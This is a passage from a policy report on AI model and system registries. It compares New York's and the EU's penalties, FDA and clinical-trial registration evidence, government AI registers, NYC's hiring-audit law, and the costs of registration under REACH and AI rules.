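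The EU AI Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not those sold or put into service for a high-risk use, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A town council therefore can't avoid registering in the EU database by choosing free software to screen benefit claims.

### Fines measured against revenue

New York's daily penalty for failing to file adds up to $365,000 over a full year. That is 0.073 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $365,000 in about 19 minutes.

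| Penalty | Maximum | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $10 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, a year without filing | $365,000 | 0.073% | 0.004% |
| New York, attorney general, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| New York, attorney general, later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| New York's first version, first violation | $10 million | 2% | 0.1% |
| EU, provider of a general-purpose model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | about 3% | 3% |

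Morrison Foerster reports that the 2026 amendment cut the maximum fines the attorney general can seek by 90 percent, to bring them closer to California's. Even the original fines would have been small for the largest laboratories, because a fixed fine matters less to a larger company.

The EU's maximum fines rise with a company's turnover. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for general-purpose models, which include the duty to notify. It must first hear the provider and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so a notification a few weeks late would be unlikely to bring a fine near the maximum. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the other maximum fines, which range from 1 per cent of turnover for giving authorities misleading information to 7 per cent for prohibited uses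 of AI.

McKernon and colleagues also want developers to pay a percentage of turnover or a fixed daily fine, depending on how serious and frequent the breaches are. They cite Pfizer's $2.3 billion penalty in 2009, about 4.6 per cent of its turnover, and Volkswagen's $4.3 billion penalty for cheating on emissions tests. These penalties punished illegal marketing and fraud, so they are good precedents for fining a developer that conceals a model or lies about it, but weak ones for fining one that files late. New York's daily penalty is the same for a missing statement as for a false one.

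The daily penalty may still be enough for now, because the companies it covers are so well known that a gap in the published list would embarrass them. However, a private laboratory determined to hide an investor's name might accept paying $365,000 a year. Losing customers would cost far more. If buyers who insisted on registration accounted for 1 per cent of a company's $10 billion in annual sales, refusing to file would cost it $100 million a year, about 270 times the state's penalty.

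### Listings passed off as approval

The more often customers have to check for a registry entry, the more it looks like a seal of quality. During the Covid pandemic, demand for masks, gloves and tests brought many new device makers onto the FDA's register, and the use of misleading "registration certificates" rose too. In March 2021 the agency asked 25 companies, 16 in China and the rest in the United States, to stop issuing them. Shaw-Dore and colleagues found the certificates circulating between manufacturers and importers, and sometimes in the papers sent to customs, so professional buyers were as exposed to them as consumers.

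The FDA argued in a notice to the industry that, because anyone can look up a registration online, a certificate seems to have no purpose except to imply approval. The same argument counts against the logo that McKernon and colleagues propose for registered AI developers, which they compare to the padlock that browsers show for secure connections. Google dropped the padlock from Chrome in 2023, after finding that only 11 per cent of participants in its research understood precisely what it meant. A digital certificate that software reads would confirm registration without giving advertisers a logo to use.

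Some companies also register products that don't belong on a register, because a listing can give false assurance. Paruthi (2024), in *Who Should Not Register or List*, an FDA training talk, says some companies list products that are not drugs because they want them to appear in drug publications. The agency warns that these companies may then owe fees and face inspections. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), putting a National Drug Code on a dietary supplement can itself be misbranding. A small AI company might similarly register a modest chatbot to look like a frontier laboratory. An AI registry should reject entries for models that fall outside its rules, and could make it an offence to present an entry as evidence of safety.

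Officials could put a fixed statement at the top of each public entry: "The developer supplied this information. Listing does not mean that any authority has found this model safe." Cloud providers and app stores should show customers the same statement instead of a tick or the word "verified".

An AI model's entry could have a separate field for government testing, listing the body, the version it tested, the risks it examined and the date, or "none" if no government body has tested the model. The FDA keeps approved and cleared devices in different databases from registered ones, so a buyer has to know which to search. A single entry showing both registration and testing would be harder to misunderstand.

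## What registration achieves and what it costs

Gatekeepers and fines can get companies onto a register. It is harder to show that registration changes what they do, because it is usually introduced alongside inspections or new standards. The best evidence comes from clinical trials. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register run by the US government, opened in 2000, and over the following years Congress and the medical journals required registration for a growing share of trials. Each entry records what the researchers plan to measure, and nobody at the register decides whether the trial is worth running.

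### Heart trials before and after 2000

The most important field in a trial's entry is the primary outcome. A team that measures twenty things will often find a statistically significant improvement in one of them by chance. If the team has already named its primary outcome in public, it can't easily present the lucky result as the aim of the trial.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8 per cent) did. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant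 benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so nearly half might have been reported as successes if the researchers could have chosen the primary outcome afterwards.

Registration can't explain all of the fall. In Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when there was no register, so their researchers can only have registered them partway through. There was also no general duty to register in 2000. The 1997 law that created the register covered only treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, the journals announced their requirement in 2004, and a broader law followed in 2007.

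Other things changed too. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow causal conclusions. Many of the earlier trials measured something intermediate, such as blood pressure or artery width, which is easier to improve than the number of heart attacks or deaths. That looks like a weak explanation for the fall in the success rate, because a rough sorting of Kaplan and Irvin's list without those trials still leaves seven successes in 14 earlier trials and one in 21 later ones.

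*Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) found a much smaller difference in a much larger sample of 1,122 randomised trials, published in December 2012 across all of medicine. Of the registered trials, 52 per cent reported a positive result, compared with 61 per cent of the unregistered ones. After adjustment for size, funding and methods, registered trials were about 13 per cent less likely to report a positive result. The difference was almost the same whether researchers had registered on time or only after the trial was under way. Late registration should constrain researchers much less, so some of the difference probably reflects the kind of researcher who registers.

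In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of p-hacking in 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one reaches statistical significance. Registration alone made no visible difference, because many entries were too vague to constrain the researchers. The signs of p-hacking were weaker where researchers had also filed a detailed analysis plan.

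An AI registry would therefore be more likely to change conduct if the entry committed the developer to something specific. New York's disclosure statement contains no such commitment. McKernon and colleagues would have developers file the results of the evaluations they have run, but an official could not tell whether a developer had left out embarrassing results. It would be better for developers to name the dangerous-capability tests in advance and state what score would count as a warning. They could file this with the confidential notice at the start of training.

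### How many trials report their results

The 2007 law also requires sponsors of many US trials to post their results within a year of finishing the main measurements. A rule that took effect in January 2017 settled which trials must report, and the FDA can fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 40.9 per cent on time and 63.8 per cent on time or late. The researchers saw no sign that the FDA had punished anyone.

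The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for company sponsors as for universities and other non-government sponsors. They were about twelve times as high for the quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials as for the quarter with the fewest. US government agencies did worst, reporting 31.4 per cent of trials on time. Large companies have staff whose job is to meet such deadlines, whereas a hospital doctor running one trial may not know that reporting is required.

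The latest American figure is a little better. According to the FDA (2026), 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on the register, so about 70 per cent had some. This count doesn't measure whether results were on time, and the agency may have selected the trials differently. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It followed up with formal noncompliance letters, most recently to the drug firms Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026).

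Europe has a newer law and seems to have improved faster. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a study of 234 drug trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 116 and late for 20, and had published nothing substantive for 98. Twenty health groups complained in June 2026. The European Medicines Agency then began to publish the share of missing results and ensured that national regulators, who enforce the law, could see which trials were overdue. One regulator had told Bruckner's organisation that it could not identify the overdue trials.

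*European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that, by the agency's count, less than 10 per cent of trials whose results are due now lack them. A fall that large, from 42 per cent within months, is probably not real. The study counted only substantive results, while the agency's figure may count any document. Regulators do not seem to check what sponsors upload, and some of the documents lack basic outcome data. A separate dashboard gives a different rate, perhaps because it lacks data on extended deadlines.

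Compliance with trial registration and reporting rules has been close to complete when sponsors wanted the regulator to approve a drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers trials behind the approval of drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Before the 2007 law applied, companies had registered 65 of 101 such trials and posted results for 10. Afterwards, they registered all 41 and posted results for every one. Before the law, 10 of the 29 trials with unfavourable results never appeared in a journal, and afterwards all six such trials did. Six trials is a small sample, but the increase in posted results is too large to be chance.

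Registration also lets outsiders find errors, because it gives them a second version to compare with the published one. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared late-stage trials published in leading journals with their register entries and found at least one discrepancy in 74 per cent, though some of these will be trivial.

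### What rivals do with published results

When companies have to publish their failures, their competitors read them. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, studied company drug projects from 2002 to 2012. The 2007 law should have mattered most for diseases where companies ran nearly all the trials, because academics already disclosed theirs under the journals' rules. In those diseases, companies suspended more projects after the law and started fewer new ones. The likelihood of suspension rose by about 5 per cent overall. Serious side effects also became less frequent in those diseases, and Hsu and colleagues estimate that the health gained from better drugs roughly equalled the health lost through abandoned projects.

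Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues examined the 2017 rule in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*. The share of mid-stage trials with results posted within two years rose from 68 to 78 per cent, and from 60 to 75 per cent for unsuccessful trials. But the median trial took about 900 days to complete, up from about 700, and companies waited longer before moving from the first phase to the second. These changes could have other causes, such as rising costs. Stronger evidence of the rule's effect is that after it, but not before, companies were less likely to start a trial while rivals had finished similar ones but not yet reported the results, which they seem to have been waiting for.

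Wang, of the University of Hong Kong's business school, found by contrast that new trials increased after companies had to report failures on unapproved products too, though most of the increase came from existing drugs. The studies look at different rules and count different things, and they leave the overall effect on innovation unsettled, but they agree that companies learn from each other's failures. Kao (2022) also found that companies in more competitive markets are less likely to disclose results.

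These effects came from publishing results, so a confidential AI registry should have little of either the benefit or the drawback. Laboratories would have no new reason to wait for each other, but they would also learn nothing from a rival's failed safety test. If officials later published test results, the drug evidence suggests that some laboratories would slow down, which people who think AI is moving too fast would welcome.

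### Registers of AI in use

Governments already run AI registers, but most list the systems that public bodies use rather than the models that companies build. The registers' main weakness is that hardly anyone knows how many entries they should contain.

Since February 2024, the British government has required its departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. In November 2024, *The Guardian* counted nine records on the register and reported that no department had added one since the requirement began. *Use of AI in Government* (House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, 2025) reports that there were 33 by January 2025. The National Audit Office had surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37 per cent were already using AI. Some of those uses were internal and needed no record,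 so the survey suggests that the register was incomplete but doesn't show how many records were missing.

For *Focus on AI in central government*, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used, and they listed 433. Only 5 per cent of these were in the public algorithm register, which then held several hundred entries, many of them from municipalities. Organisations had no general legal duty to register, so the low figure was not evidence of lawbreaking. It does show that a register can have many entries and still cover very few of the systems in use.

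US federal agencies have compiled yearly inventories of their AI uses since a 2020 executive order, though the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that 20 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but that 15 of the inventories had gaps or errors. The consolidated inventory published in December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses. The totals don't separate growth in AI use from improvements in reporting.

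New York City's hiring-audit law, Local Law 144, covers private employers and has no central register. Employers post the information themselves, as frontier developers will do with their model reports under the state's RAISE Act. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

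For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for postings from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. These low counts do not establish widespread violation, because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer whose recruiters can outweigh a tool's score may decide it has nothing to post. An outsider who finds no posting cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, uses one that falls outside the law, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

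Most of the audits that did appear were favourable. They usually compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the posted ratios were above it. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results had the strongest reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. The city's guidance also lets a vendor pool data from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that pooling blurs differences between positions, so a fair-looking average could hide an unfair result for one job.

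Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, but few applicants could complain because they had no way to know that a tool had rejected them. The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) found in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that the city had received two complaints in two years. City staff had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

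Clinical trials have the same difficulty in principle. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the 500,000 studies on the register fall outside the legal duty to report. DeVito and colleagues could still list the breaches because each entry records the facts that decide whether the law applies, such as the product type and trial phase. Sponsors are also responsible for what they have entered, even if it is out of date.

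New York City could get most of this benefit by requiring every large employer to declare each year whether it uses an automated hiring tool and, if it claims the law does not apply to it, why. A false "no" would be an offence that officials could prove, whereas an employer's empty web page does not show whether it broke the law. The public declaration suggested earlier for frontier model developers near a compute threshold would serve the same purpose.

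### The European chemicals register

Since 2008, the EU's chemicals law, REACH, has required companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. Larger quantities require more data. Companies may not sell a substance the law covers unless it is registered. By the last deadline for existing substances, in mid-2018, thousands of companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations for 21,551 substances.

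The European Commission's 2018 review of the law estimated that meeting the first two deadlines, in 2010 and 2013, cost roughly €2.5 billion. Most of this went to collecting, buying and assembling data rather than to the agency's fees.

Much of the data was poor. The agency checks every file for completeness before it issues a registration number, but not for the quality of its data. The law originally required it to examine the contents of only 5 per cent of files, and the EU raised this to 20 per cent in 2020. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reviewed files for the substances sold in the largest quantities and reported in 2018 that about a third broke the law's data requirements. About three quarters of the files the agency examined that year lacked important safety information, though it tends to pick files that look doubtful. The companies that submitted these files had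 valid registration numbers and could go on selling in the meantime.

REACH charges small firms lower fees to protect them. Under the scale set in 2015, a large company joining a shared registration for more than 1,000 tonnes a year paid €25,274, and a firm with fewer than ten employees paid €1,264. But companies that register the same substance must also share the cost of the data, and a newcomer buys access from those who paid for the studies. Access can cost tens of thousands of euros, and the law gives small firms no automatic discount. Some companies told the Commission's consultants that they had withdrawn substances rather than pay.

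An AI registry would do better to ask for a few facts and verify them than to demand a full safety file from every registrant and check only that no field is blank.

### The price of an entry

The most detailed cost estimate for an AI register comes from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to stop registering AI systems that their providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules. It assumes that a company needs at most 2.5 hours to understand the requirements, create an account and upload its entries, which comes to €100 at €40 an hour.

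The Commission then estimated the number of companies. About 222,750 EU companies with at least ten employees use AI. It assumed that a third of them also develop it, that 10 per cent of those have high-risk products, and that a fifth of those could claim the exemption:

222,750 × 1/3 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1,485 companies

At €100 each, dropping the duty would save €148,500 a year, about 0.05 per cent of the €297 million or more that the Commission expected its AI amendments to save annually. That would pay for about two and a half national officials at the €60,000 a year the document allows for each.

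The estimate is rough because every figure in it except the number of companies using AI is an assumption, and a provider with forty products would spend more than 2.5 hours. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would still be small. An exempted provider must also work out and document why it qualifies, whether or not it registers, and that takes more effort than entering the answer in a form.

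Producing the evidence costs much more than registering. The same document puts the average cost of documentation and providing information at about €8,000 for a high-risk system, 80 times the cost of registration. It also cites an earlier estimate of €100 million to €500 million a year for all providers to comply with the high-risk rules, excluding outside checks. Abolishing the register would remove very little of this cost, though critics of registration sometimes quote totals like these.

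The closest figure for the cost of registering frontier models comes from the US Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company (83 a quarter). At an assumed $150 an hour, each company would spend about $50,000 a year. On the chip assumptions used for Northlight, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at $2 an hour. A year of reports would therefore cost less than 0.04 per cent of the cost of one run. The department's estimate covers the paperwork but not the safety tests whose results companies would have reported.

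The table sets these figures beside those for older registries. The times are official estimates, rounded, and leave out lawyers and consultants.

| Entry | Fee | Time to file | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI system, EU database | None | Up to 2.5 hours per company | About €8,000 for documentation and information |
| Frontier model reports, US proposal of 2024 | None | About 333 hours a year per company | Tests and security work, not included |
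| US trademark | $350 per class | Under an hour | Proof of use |
| US aircraft | $5 | About half an hour | Proof of ownership |
| US drug listing | None | A few hours at most | None for the listing; clinical trials for a new drug's approval |
| EU chemical, over 1,000 tonnes, shared file | €25,274 for a large company under the 2015 scale | Varies widely | A share of the safety studies |

### Who feels the cost

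The hours and fees are trivial for a large AI developer, and one that already tests its models has paid for most of the evidence. Its main worries are that a filing might reveal useful information to rivals and that prosecutors could use a mistake in it against the company. Allowing a few narrowly defined fields to stay confidential would ease the first worry more than any cut in paperwork. New tests would be expensive even for a large developer, which is one reason to treat a testing requirement as a separate question from registration.

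New York's developers will also pay for the regulator. Suppose the scheme costs $5 million a year to run and eight companies register, with combined revenues of $1 trillion, including their parent groups. If the state divides the bill equally, each company pays $625,000, more than the $365,000 in daily penalties for a year without filing. If it divides the bill in proportion to revenue, a company with $500 million in revenue pays $2,500. The formula will therefore matter far more to the smallest registrant than the length of the form.

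When the Commission asked a panel of small and medium-sized firms about the AI Act, the most common difficulty, named by 30 per cent, was uncertainty about its scope and the applicable rules. Only 12 per cent mentioned limited resources, and 8 per cent mentioned bureaucratic hurdles or duplication. A firm that is unsure whether the law covers it may pay a lawyer several thousand euros to find out whether it has to complete a €100 form.

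A compute threshold avoids most of this expense because nearly all small developers can tell at once that they are far below it. The provider of a hiring tool, however, has to interpret phrases such as "narrow procedural task", so clear official examples would probably save it more money than a shorter registration form.
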